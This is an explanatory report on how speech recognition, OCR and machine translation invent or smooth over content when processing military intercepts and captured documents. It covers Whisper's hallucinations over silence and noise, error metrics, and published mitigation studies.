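# Invented Content in Machine Transcription and Translation of Intercepts and Captured Documents

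## How an intercept or a captured page becomes English text

Militaries and intelligence services collect more foreign speech and writing than their linguists can listen to or read, so they process much of it with software. Speech recognition turns a recording into text in the same language, and optical character recognition (OCR) does the same for an image of a page. Machine translation then translates the text into a language the analyst knows. All of these programs sometimes get a word wrong or leave one out. Newer systems also make two mistakes that are harder to notice. They sometimes write fluent sentences with no basis in the recording or the page, which researchers call hallucination, though "fabrication" describes it better. They can also turn garbled input into clean prose, a mistake called smoothing, so the reader cannot tell that the input was garbled.

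### One call and one page

Two hypothetical items can represent the millions of real ones: a forty-second call in Arabic between two men on a bad mobile line, and a handwritten Arabic note found in a house search, with two names, a date and one line crossed out.

The Combined Media Processing Center-Qatar, a US Defense Department facility, worked through the papers and tapes of the former Iraqi government, mostly by hand. It described its procedures in a released manual dated 2005 and 2006. By September 2005 the center had about 1,000 staff and had processed more than 114 million pages. Software can now do several of the steps in the manual, but the order of work is much the same.

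Some information is lost during collection, before transcription or translation begins. The telephone network strips the highest and lowest frequencies from a voice before anyone records it. Details of where a captured note was found, such as which drawer it lay in, are lost unless the soldier who boxed it wrote them down. When a shipment arrives with little or no such information, the Qatar manual requires linguists to sample the documents to find out what they are.

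Next, a person or a program selects which material to process. The call may go through a filter on phone numbers and then a voice activity detector, a small program that marks which stretches of a recording contain speech. In some systems, only those stretches go on to the next step. The note goes through triage. Linguists in Qatar looked at every paper document and set aside parking tickets, newspapers and phone books as having no intelligence value, unless someone had written on them.

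A speech recognizer now transcribes the call in Arabic, losing the tone of voice and usually the hesitations. For the note, character recognition keeps the letters but loses the handwriting, the layout and perhaps the crossing-out, which may be the most interesting thing on the page. Scanner operators in Qatar selected automatic text processing only for mostly typewritten papers, so handwriting went to a linguist. A vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) can turn a handwritten page into text whether or not a linguist looks at the page.

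Speaker diarization also divides the recorded call into stretches and labels who speaks in each, but its output omits any doubt about where one voice stopped and the other began. Translators in Qatar wrote UNKNOWN MALE when they did not know who was talking.

Translation removes the dialect, the degree of politeness and any ambiguity that English forces the translator to settle. Linguists in Qatar usually just summarized each file in English and translated the full text only when an analyst asked for it. Software makes it practical to translate everything, and some models do so without transcribing the speech first. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, OpenAI's open speech model, which can write English straight from foreign speech. If an agency uses Whisper this way, a linguist has no Arabic transcript to compare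 with the English.

Indexing makes the text searchable. The Hill's *Docs reveal how NSA turns phone calls into searchable text* reports that documents Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency, describe rough transcripts of phone calls that analysts could search for words such as "detonator". If the speech recognizer got that word wrong, the search misses the call, and the analyst has no way of knowing.

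A summary then replaces the text, and the speakers' own wording is lost. The Qatar summaries answered who, what, when, where, why and how. When one ran past 4,000 characters, the database field held only a short gist and the longer version went into an attached file. Finally, a report writer combines several related files into one intelligence report, whose reader may not be able to tell which sentence came from a call on a bad mobile line.

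Most of what transcription and translation leave out is still in the original scan or recording. In Qatar, the scanned original stayed linked to its record, and a second linguist checked the record against it. In Israeli military systems, however, listening to the original audio of an intercepted call is an extra step, according to *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025).

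The Qatar manual also explained how linguists should flag details that a source did not specify. Its sample summary of a letter about chemical weapons ends with a translator's comment that the exact location, weapons and aircraft types are unspecified, whereas software normally adds no such comment.

### Text one token at a time

The reason lies in how the software produces text. Most of the leading recognizers and translators write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Let x be the input, which may be the sound, the image of the page or the foreign sentence, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the output tokens. The model gives a whole output this probability:

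p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the text so far. The program picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text.

Suppose a recognizer has written "The trucks leave on", and static covers what comes next. It might compute a probability of 0.40 for "Friday", 0.35 for "Thursday" and 0.25 for everything else combined, so it writes "Friday". On a clear line, with "Friday" at 0.99, it would produce an identical transcript. Once written, "Friday" raises the probability of phrases that often follow it, such as "after prayers". If that phrase gets 0.50, the whole ending has a probability of 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. By the model's own probabilities, the ending is probably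 wrong, but it reads like any other sentence. Software can save these probabilities, but an ordinary transcript leaves them out.

The less information the input provides, the more the output depends on the language prior, meaning the text the model rates as likely before it takes the input into account. The model outputs a token at every step, so it doesn't leave a visible gap where the input is unclear. Unless its training transcripts included markers such as "inaudible", that token will be a word or the signal to stop. Whisper has a special token for audio without speech, but it applies to a whole segment of up to 30 seconds and cannot mark one muffled word.

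Radford and colleagues saw a clear effect of the language prior in early Whisper models, which wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many of the training transcripts named the speaker, even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal who is speaking. A short extra round of training on transcripts without such names removed the behavior.

Some recognizers do not feed their earlier output back in. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents recognizers for more than 1,600 languages, includes models with and without this feedback. One version puts a single layer on top of the part that encodes the sound and trains it with a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to assign letters to short slices of audio. The other version adds a decoder of the kind found in large language models. A CTC model is less able to continue from earlier text when the sound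 is unclear, so its mistakes tend to be recognizable as odd spellings and broken words.

Buyers who go by accuracy rankings will mostly end up with decoders that generate text token by token. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, and in the March 2026 standings these decoders had the best English results. The best CTC model ranked 34th, although it ran about five times as fast as the leader. The difference in accuracy was not huge, at roughly 7.4 errors per hundred words against the leader's 5.4, and the large Whisper model did no better than the CTC model.

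### Four kinds of error

Suppose one of the men on the phone says, in Arabic, "Do not send the trucks to the bridge before Friday."

A substitution replaces one word with another. The wrong word corresponds to a sound in the recording, so a linguist who plays it back can usually hear how the error happened.

An omission can drop a time limit from an order and leave "Do not send the trucks to the bridge." The sentence is still grammatical, so the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

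Speech recognizers such as Whisper can add words that nobody said. For example, a man finishes his sentence, the line hisses for six seconds, and the transcript continues, "Tell your brother to bring the others." The severity of these errors matters as much as their rate. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of human-annotated recognizer hallucinations, grades them as minor, moderate or severe. For three of the recognizers, most hallucinations were minor insertions, but more than a quarter severely distorted the meaning. For another three, more than 38% did. These percentages are estimates because a language model, GPT-4o mini, did the grading.

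Smoothing starts from damaged input, such as a call that gives an order but is half covered by static. Where a careful linguist would write "… not … trucks … bridge … Friday", the software writes "The trucks will not reach the bridge until Friday." This is not quite fabrication, because four of those words were in the recording. But the software has turned an order into a forecast and removed the gaps that would have warned the reader. Even a correct guess would do harm, because an analyst would give it the same weight as a sentence that came through clearly.

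Commercial products advertise a feature that resembles smoothing but is milder. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested dictation systems on messages that one speaker read aloud. In a quiet room, a setting in Google's Gemini that removes fillers, repeats and false starts cut the error rate from 6.9% to 3.9%, measured against the text the speaker meant to send. People dictating emails want this cleanup, but an analyst may want to know that the man on the phone said "Thursday" and then corrected himself.

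Researchers do not all classify these errors the same way. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) separates invented content from sound-alike substitutions, omissions and meaningless repetition. However, it also counts a serious contradiction of the original as hallucination, so a single misheard "not" can qualify.

### What word error rate counts

The usual score for a recognizer is word error rate (WER). A program aligns the machine's text with the reference text, a correct human transcript, using as few edits as possible. It counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference text (N):

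WER = (S + D + I) / N

The sentence about the trucks has ten words, so each error costs 10%.

| Machine output | Errors | WER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not send **those** trucks to the bridge before Friday | 1 substitution | 10% | unchanged |
| Do **now** send the trucks to the bridge before Friday | 1 substitution | 10% | reversed |
| Do send the trucks to the bridge before Friday | 1 deletion | 10% | reversed |
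| **Don't** send the trucks to the bridge before Friday | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 20% | unchanged |

The harmless "those" gets the same score as the "now" that reverses the order, and the contraction, which doesn't change the meaning, gets a worse one. Researchers deal with the contraction by standardizing both texts before they compare them. Radford and colleagues found that this lowered WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets. Standardizing doesn't change the score for "now" in place of "not". It can also hide errors. The leaderboard's procedure, for example, deletes filler words before scoring, so a system that drops every hesitation isn't penalized.

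*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that word error rate (WER) treats every type of error as equally important. In its example, a recognizer replaces a word with either "Patricia", which is the same part of speech as the correct word, or "playing", which does not fit, and the score is the same. For intelligence work, the better-fitting error may well be worse, because a wrong name reads naturally, while "playing" in the wrong place looks odd and sends the reader back to the audio.

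A word error rate (WER) doesn't show whether errors are spread out or clustered. Mansoor and colleagues point out that a WER of 9% on eleven sentences of similar length could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise perfect text. Two of the systems they tested, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, scored 7.4% and 7.3% on quiet English. When the speaker whispered, they scored 34.7% and 8.8%, and missing words accounted for almost all of the difference. There were only 16 whispered messages, all from one person, so the exact figures could easily change.

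WER can also exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors and a model can insert any number of them. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) reports runs in which Whisper repeated itself so often that its word accuracy, normally 100% minus WER, fell to −2061%. Anyone would notice a transcript like that, but one invented sentence in a long call barely changes the score.

### Known uses and missing figures

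Governments have disclosed some of the uses, and leaks and reporting have exposed others. The oldest use is bulk search. The Intercept (2015), drawing on the Snowden documents, described wide use of speech recognition at the NSA. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief as expecting AI to be "much faster" at tasks that now take days or weeks.

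Machine translation is also used to help analysts who do not know the language. IARPA's *MATERIAL* (2022) describes a program of the US intelligence agencies' research office in which an analyst types an English query, such as "air attack", and gets short English summaries of matching speech and text in Pashto, Somali or one of seven other languages. The program scored systems on whether they found the relevant items without many false alarms. That measure does not show whether each sentence in a summary is right. NATO has made limited use of AI translation between English and French since September 2023, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026), which also describes a shortage of military linguists. Field interpreting is the most visible use. Simkins (2025), in *Soldiers stress-test translator tech to bridge allied language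 gaps*, reports on American soldiers who tried out a phone app with Angolan counterparts. Unlike people on an intercepted call, speakers using the app can object when a translation makes no sense.

Figures on how well these steps work in classified settings are mostly secret. The ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties group, sued for NSA studies of the agency's own use of AI, which includes processing human language, and had received none of them when it filed the complaint. The Intercept reported that GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, complained in a 2009 internal assessment that the results of American speech-recognition evaluations were not public. Public scores come from other kinds of speech. Srivastav and colleagues rank speech recognizers on audiobooks, business meetings, TED talks, earnings calls and European Parliament speeches, among other sources, but not on intercepted calls.

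## Keeping a speech recognizer from writing sentences nobody said

Intercepted calls contain long stretches without speech, such as when someone puts the phone down to fetch a relative, a truck passes, or the line stays open after both speakers have finished. The correct transcript of such a stretch is empty, but the speech recognizer Whisper usually writes something. Most research on the problem concerns Whisper, partly because so many people use it. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that the large-v3 version gets about 4.6 million downloads a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

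### Why Whisper writes over silence

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter clips to that length. An encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the text from them.

When a call ends with six seconds of hiss, the input x nearly drops out of the formula for the next token, and the language prior takes over:

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) ≈ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

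The output now depends mostly on the text Whisper learned from. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and nobody checked by hand that the text matched the sound. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) say in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that some silence, noise and music probably came with unrelated text, and that the model learned to connect them.

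The invented phrases suggest that much of this text came from video subtitles. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on about 300,000 sound files without speech. A quarter of the invented transcripts read "thank you" and another tenth "thanks for watching". A credit to the volunteer subtitlers of Amara.org appeared hundreds of times. The stock phrases differ by language, and a common Russian one means "to be continued".

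The decoder could still stop, but only if it scores the end-of-text token above every word in its vocabulary, which it rarely does straight away when the audio is noise. Zolkepli tested three OpenAI versions on 1,810 clips without speech, and all three output at least a full stop on every clip.

As a safeguard, Whisper's standard software discards a segment, but only if the model gives "no speech" a probability above 0.6 and the average log probability of the written tokens is below −1.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.37. Aparin and colleagues point out that the model often gives invented text a high probability and "no speech" a low one, so the software keeps the segment.

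Sometimes the decoder gets stuck in a loop. It writes a phrase, the phrase makes a second copy more likely, and two copies make a third even more likely. Clear speech would normally move the decoder on to new words, but hiss contains no words to transcribe. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, give the example of a sentence about an unpopular officer that was transcribed as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of".

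Their tests also indicate that the loops come from feeding earlier text back into the recognizer. The team, which includes a researcher from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, blanked out 30% of the audio in about 26,000 short English recordings. The small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. For Wav2Vec2, a CTC recognizer that does not feed its text back in, under 2% of the inserted words were in loops.

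Loops are at least easy to see, and a short program can delete them, but they distort average error rates. In Zolkepli's tests, one retrained version of Whisper had a word error rate of 60.7% on Malaysian speech, which fell to 33.9% when the roughly 1% of clips with loops were left out.

### The aphasia recordings and the hospitals

In the best-known early study, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper service on 13,140 short segments of recorded interviews. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group. The team transcribed the segments in April 2023 and again in May, then picked out those where the two transcripts differed and were longer than the human one. A manual check confirmed invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the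 method missed any invention that was the same both times.

The researchers classed 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful, because they contained violence, made-up facts about people, or language that falsely suggested a broadcaster or website as the source. One speaker mentioned three guys who provided care. Whisper's transcript included invented names for two of them and the words "the leader of the related units were my uncle". Another speaker was describing a boy with an umbrella, and Whisper added "so he killed a number of people". If Whisper invented a detail like the uncle's role while transcribing an intercept, it could easily end up in a report.

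Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Pauses and background noise made up 41% of the aphasia group's recordings and 15% of the control group's. In a statistical model that adjusted for age, education and other traits, going from no pauses to nothing but pauses multiplied the odds of an invention by about 2.6. Pauses are only part of the explanation, because within the aphasia group, segments with inventions were on average only slightly more non-vocal (42.4%) than the rest (40.6%).

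By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it still invented content in only 12 of the 187 segments. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented content when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison was biased against Whisper because they had chosen the 187 segments on which Whisper failed.

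In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool Nabla had built on Whisper, even though OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Schellmann also co-wrote the aphasia study. Nabla said the tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note.

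The article gives no error rate for these notes, and outsiders could not have measured one, because Nabla's tool erases the audio. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," said William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer. A doctor can at least compare the notes with their memory of the visit, but an analyst who gets a transcript without the recording has nothing to compare it with.

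### Why published rates run from 1% to 100%

Published figures for how often Whisper invents text range from about 1% to 97.0%. Barański and colleagues found words in 40.3% of their files. Zolkepli found that large-v3 wrote words on 61.9% of silent clips, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips with other non-speech sounds. Koenecke and colleagues found a rate of about 1%, but nearly all their segments contained speech, so Whisper usually had something to transcribe.

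Much of the remaining difference comes from what researchers count as output. For example, several teams ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of jackhammers, engines, street music and other city noises. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output and found it for 99.97% of clips. Aparin and colleagues left out the clips that Whisper's safeguard would discard and got about 96%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) discarded a clip whenever the "no speech" probability alone exceeded 0.6, which left 76.08%.

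Even the 99.97% is less alarming than it looks, because more than half of the clips in that test produced just the word "so" and only 8.5% produced more than five tokens. An analyst can ignore a stray "so" but could be misled by the longer inventions.

The type of test audio also affects the result. *The Null Token Knows* (2026) reports that large-v3 wrote words on 25% of silent clips, well below Zolkepli's 61.9%. Zolkepli's silent clips contained different levels of faint room noise, and there were only 42 of them, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. In *The Null Token Knows*, the medium-sized Whisper wrote nothing on silence but wrote words on 99% of noise clips. A buyer who tests only on pure silence could therefore give a perfect score to a model that fails on almost any real noise.

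When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to set lengths, large-v3 wrote words on 52.1% of them at one second and 62.3% at thirty seconds, but only 11.6% at ten.

The problem is hard to see in many test collections because their makers have cut out everything except speech, whereas intercepted calls arrive uncut. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 looped or wrote words where a voice detector found no speech. Such clips made up 54.70% of AudioSet, which consists of uncut YouTube sound, but only 0.41% of GigaSpeech, which keeps just the speech from podcasts and YouTube, and 0.05% of recordings of the European Parliament.

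The most useful figures for a phone call come from another experiment by Barański and colleagues. They took 80 English recordings of about ten seconds that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They detected inventions in 0.3% of the files with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. Silence caused nearly as many inventions as noise. They counted only loops and phrases from a list, so the real rates are higher. Short pauses between sentences seem mostly harmless compared with long gaps.

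### Cutting out the gaps first

The obvious remedy is a voice activity detector that removes stretches without speech before Whisper gets the audio. Barański and colleagues compared two free detectors, WebRTC and Silero, on speech with added sounds. Without a detector, Whisper inserted so much text that the word error rate reached 104.8%. The rate was 68.3% with WebRTC and 8.0% with Silero. A buyer therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim to use voice activity detection unless the vendor also names the detector.

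Even Silero lets some noise through. Wang and colleagues cite a test on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, in which Silero classified only 61% of the clips correctly. The recognizer may still write nothing on a clip that gets through, so it invents text on fewer clips than Silero lets through. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested WhisperX, a package that puts a detector in front of Whisper, on three sets of non-speech sounds. It wrote words on an average of 5.24% of clips. It also lost none of the real speech in their audiobook test.

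However, audiobook readers speak clearly into a good microphone, so the test is weak evidence about a man who mutters or stands across the room. If the detector misses him, the recognizer never gets his words, and the transcript shows no sign that he spoke. Current commercial systems vary a lot on faint speech. Mansoor and colleagues tested two dictation systems that each had an 8.2% error rate in a quiet room. When the speaker whispered, the rate rose to 30.5% for one and 8.9% for the other. Their test does not show which component was responsible. Radio and telephone distortion makes speech even harder to detect.

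An agency can limit the damage by recording the start and end times of all the stretches of audio the detector removes and marking each one as a gap in the transcript. A linguist can then listen to the gaps in the most important calls.

### Changing the settings

Operators can also make Whisper's built-in safeguard stricter by lowering its "no speech" threshold, but how well this works depends on the version. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 for large-v3, the model still produced words on about 46% of non-speech clips. Lowering it to 0.4 for the medium version reduced that rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, but raised the share of real speech discarded from 0.14% to 0.80%.

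Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse one error is than the other, and *The Null Token Knows* advises operators to decide this before choosing a setting. Given 1,000 stretches of audio, 300 of them without speech, the medium version at a threshold of 0.6 would invent text in about 88 and discard one stretch of real speech. At 0.4 it would invent text in about 39 and discard five or six. The lower threshold prevents about 49 inventions but loses fewer than five additional stretches of speech, so it is worth using unless a lost stretch is more than ten times as bad as an invented one. Losses would probably be higher on a poor line, because the 0.80% loss rate also comes from audiobooks.

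Other settings can increase inventions. Whisper can keep several candidate texts as it transcribes and choose the best at the end. This often improves accuracy on speech, but Barański and colleagues found that going from one candidate to five raised the rate of detected inventions from 19.5% to 28.2%. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models at scale, leaves out Whisper's thresholds, so some operators cannot adjust the safeguard at all.

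### Deleting known phrases

Because Whisper often repeats the same stock phrases, a program can find and delete them in the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues compiled a list of these phrases, deleted them along with loops, and reduced the word error rate on speech with added sounds from 104.8% to 17.1%. Adding Silero lowered the rate to 6.5%, the best result in their comparison. They also detected no inventions after using the method, but that result is meaningless because they detected inventions by looking for loops and listed phrases, which the method had already removed.

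"Thank you" is the most common invented phrase, but it has to stay off the list of phrases to delete because people really do say it. Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases in 100 languages and found that about half of what large-v3 wrote over clips without speech was on the list, but so was about a fifth of its output on clips with speech from the same source. A list like this is safe only for audio that a detector has already marked as containing no speech.

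Such a list also misses the inventions that matter most. Of the 121,378 inventions that Barański and colleagues collected, about 40,000 appeared only once. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the example of a car horn that Whisper transcribed as "the train is coming up". No list would contain that sentence, and it would look like real information in an intercept.

### Retraining the model to stay silent

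Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on new examples. The simplest version pairs noise with an empty transcript as the correct output. Wang and colleagues retrained large-v3's whole decoder this way on 105 hours of noise and music. Afterwards, the model produced text for only 0.01% of the city-noise clips, but it could also no longer transcribe speech, with a word error rate of 100% on audiobooks.

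Wang and colleagues then tried a narrower change. Each layer of the decoder has 20 attention heads, units that control which parts of the earlier text the decoder draws on. Switching off three of them cut the rate of invented text on city noise from 99.97% to 24.10%. Retraining only those three cut it to 15.51%, while the error rate on clear audiobooks rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. The number of inventions longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. The only speech they tested was in English.

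Zolkepli's comparison shows why testing only in English is not enough. It covers three OpenAI versions and two that the company Mesolitica had fine-tuned for Malay on data that included non-speech audio. Zolkepli counted inventions and also tested, in 83 languages, whether each version could still transcribe the stock phrases when a synthetic voice said them.

| Whisper version | Wrote words on silence | Wrote words on non-speech sounds | Recovered phrases really spoken |
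|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| large-v3 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 35.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay version of turbo | 16.7% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The quieter versions delete real speech. For example, the Malay version of turbo wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated a word or phrase. The Malay version of large-v2 matched large-v3 on English audiobooks. But across 58 languages, it typically made more than one error per character, compared with 0.075 for large-v3. Specializing in Malay explains some of that lost accuracy, so the table alone does not prove that training on noise was the cause.

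Zolkepli's own training runs, which fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 pairs, are better evidence. Both runs in each pair used some real speech, along with noise, music and silence that had empty transcripts. One of the two also used 22,845 synthetic clips of a voice saying the stock phrases. The quietest run without those clips recovered only 29.2% of spoken phrases, while the best run with them recovered 82.7%, more than the original model, and wrote words on just one of the 42 silent clips.

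This result is promising, but the best run's error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its average character error rate across the 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. The best run also still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without speech. The original model did so on 99.9%, but that was nearly guaranteed, since Zolkepli had collected those recordings because large-v3 failed on them. None of the tests used telephone audio.

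### Steering the model while it runs

Steering changes the numbers inside a model during transcription and leaves its training alone. Aparin and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the encoder's numbers as 10,240 features, only 50 of which are active at any moment. They trained a classifier to predict from these features whether Whisper would invent text, and selected the ten features that predicted it best. During transcription, the software shifts each of the ten:

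z′ = z + α · s · z̄

Here z is the feature's current value, z̄ is its average, α is the strength of the shift, and s is +1 or −1, whichever makes an invention less likely. The extra network then converts the features back, and Whisper continues as usual. Applying this method at two layers of large-v3 reduced the rate of inventions from 86.88% to 27.33% across about 27,000 non-speech clips.

English transcription got moderately worse, with the error rate on clear audiobooks rising from 2.11% to 3.70%. Mandarin transcription became almost useless. The share of wrong characters rose from 9.29% to 59.92% on one set of recordings and from 10.54% to 66.24% on another. Aparin and colleagues think this happened because nobody had trained the extra network on Chinese speech. Even without steering, inserting the network roughly doubled the Mandarin error rate. An agency that collects Pashto would have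 to repeat such a test in Pashto before it switched steering on.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala steer the decoder instead. They compare its internal state on noise clips where it invented text with its state on clips where it correctly produced no text, and remove the part of the state that differs most. They apply the change only if Whisper gives some probability to "no speech". The rate at which large-v3 invented text on city noise fell from 76.08% to 2.74%. Its error rate on audiobooks rose from 4.06% to 6.17%, and it discarded 2.86% of clear speech clips as silence.

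In the same comparison, WhisperX was almost as good as steering at preventing inventions, averaging 5.24% against 4.09%, and it lost no speech. A good detector is therefore the better place to start for most purposes. Steering is more useful when a detector can't be run before the model.

### Newer recognizers

Whisper also produces training data for other models. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper learned from Whisper's transcripts. Nvidia also used Whisper to build Granary, a collection in 25 languages, and trained its Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet recognizers on it. In each case, the developers first filtered out bad transcripts. Zolkepli argues that this filtering removes invented text from the training data but doesn't stop the new model from inventing text, because the model sees almost no noise clips paired with empty transcripts and so never learns to write nothing.

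The argument is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of these models. Other evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues note that Distil-Whisper's developers reported fewer inventions on long recordings than with the original, and Nvidia added non-speech audio to Canary's training. But *HALAS* finds that different recognizers invent very similar text. Inheritance could explain this, but so could learning from the same kind of internet video. All the recognizers in *HALAS* invented text, in 21.4% to 43.8% of its difficult recordings. Only about 1.1% had loops, so deleting loops would leave most of the invented text in place.

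Many recent recognizers replace Whisper's decoder with a ready-made large language model. Ginjala and colleagues found that whether the stronger language prior causes more inventions depends on the design. With 30% of the audio blanked out, Whisper large-v3 inserted 10,365 words, while Qwen3-ASR, which uses a language model from Alibaba, inserted 1,353. IBM's larger Granite model also uses a language model but inserted 10,187 words, about half of them in loops. The researchers suspect the cause is Granite's heavy compression of the audio before it reaches the language model. However, the models also had different training data, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

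When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into the recordings, Qwen3-ASR's error rate barely changed, while Whisper's and Granite's rose steadily with the length of the silence. Qwen3-ASR is clearly the better choice on these tests, which all used English sentences read aloud, and it makes far fewer mistakes than Whisper. But a reader is less likely to notice its mistakes than Whisper's, because only 3% of its insertions were loops and 44% were words that changed the content.

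Speech recognizers can invent words during speech as well as silence. Whisper large-v3 inserted about ten words for every hundred spoken in Indian-accented English, compared with about one for American speakers. In one case, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". A larger model is not always safer, since the medium version inserted fewer than two words per hundred on the same Indian-accented recordings.

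Developers are also trying to prevent invented text in newer models such as NIM4-ASR, a recognizer built on a language model. Its developers trained it with added noise and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports invented text in 0.002% of samples on Mandarin tests. But those tests used ordinary speech collections, which seldom trigger the problem, as Zolkepli's search showed.

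*Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes a way to reduce invented text without retraining the recognizer. At each step, the software keeps only tokens with at least 55% of the top token's probability and chooses among them by how well the audio supports each one. This repaired 53% of 800 test cases for Qwen3-ASR and had little effect on the transcription of ordinary speech. Using the audio score alone, without the probability limit, raised the word error rate by more than 600 percentage points.

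Unlike recognizers, audio language models can answer a user's questions about a recording. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), researchers gave eleven of these models white noise and asked what the speaker said. Six reported speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie," and a model from Xiaomi answered "Thank you for watching!" Only one of the eleven replied that the recording was white noise. These models are no longer the newest, and a single example does not show how often such errors occur. The question also assumed that there was a speaker, as an analyst's question about an intercept easily might.

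## Transcribing noisy radio and telephone recordings

Most tests for invented text use recordings made with good microphones. Intercepted audio has passed through a telephone network or radio link, which removes some speech sounds and adds noise.

### What the channel does to speech

A traditional telephone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz. Shortwave radio, which armies use over long distances, is often narrower. *RADE* (2025), which presents a new way to send speech by shortwave, simulates a conventional voice link by keeping only 300 to 2,700 hertz. Much of the difference between "s", "f" and "th" lies above both upper limits, so these consonants become hard to tell apart. The recognizer then chooses between similar words using its language prior.

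Shortwave signals also fade. They bounce off electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere, and *Classification of Radio Signals and HF Transmission Modes with Deep Learning* (2019) explains that copies of the signal arrive by several paths and interfere with each other. A fade can remove a syllable or half a sentence. If the receiver is slightly off the transmitter's frequency, every frequency in the voice shifts by the same amount, and even a loud voice sounds unnatural.

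Digital radios and mobile phones use a codec, which compresses the voice into a small stream of bits and rebuilds it at the other end. A weakening digital signal tends to break down suddenly, once there are more bit errors than the radio can correct, whereas an analogue signal gets gradually noisier. Many decoders fill a short gap by repeating the last good fragment, which can replace a missing consonant with a longer vowel.

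| Event on the channel | Effect on the speech | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker starts before the push-to-talk key connects | First syllable missing | Lost "not" or first name |
| Squelch, the circuit that mutes an idle radio, cuts in late | Burst of hiss after the last word | Extra word or stock phrase |
| Two stations transmit at once | Voices mix, or the stronger signal covers the weaker | One sentence built from two speakers |
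| Speaker shouts | Higher pitch, longer vowels | Wrong words |
| Engine runs nearby | Noise covers low frequencies, so "d" resembles "t" | Wrong or missing short words |

A clipped start is especially dangerous in Arabic, because the word for "not" comes first in a negative command. *Lā tursil*, "do not send", becomes *tursil*, "you send".

### Tests on radio speech

The largest public effort was *Robust Automatic Transcription of Speech* (RATS), which DARPA, the American defense research agency, began in 2010. Its program summary calls existing software "inadequate for most noisy or degraded speech signals" of military interest. Despite its name, the program did not score full transcripts. Its four tasks were detecting speech, identifying the language, identifying the speaker and finding keywords.

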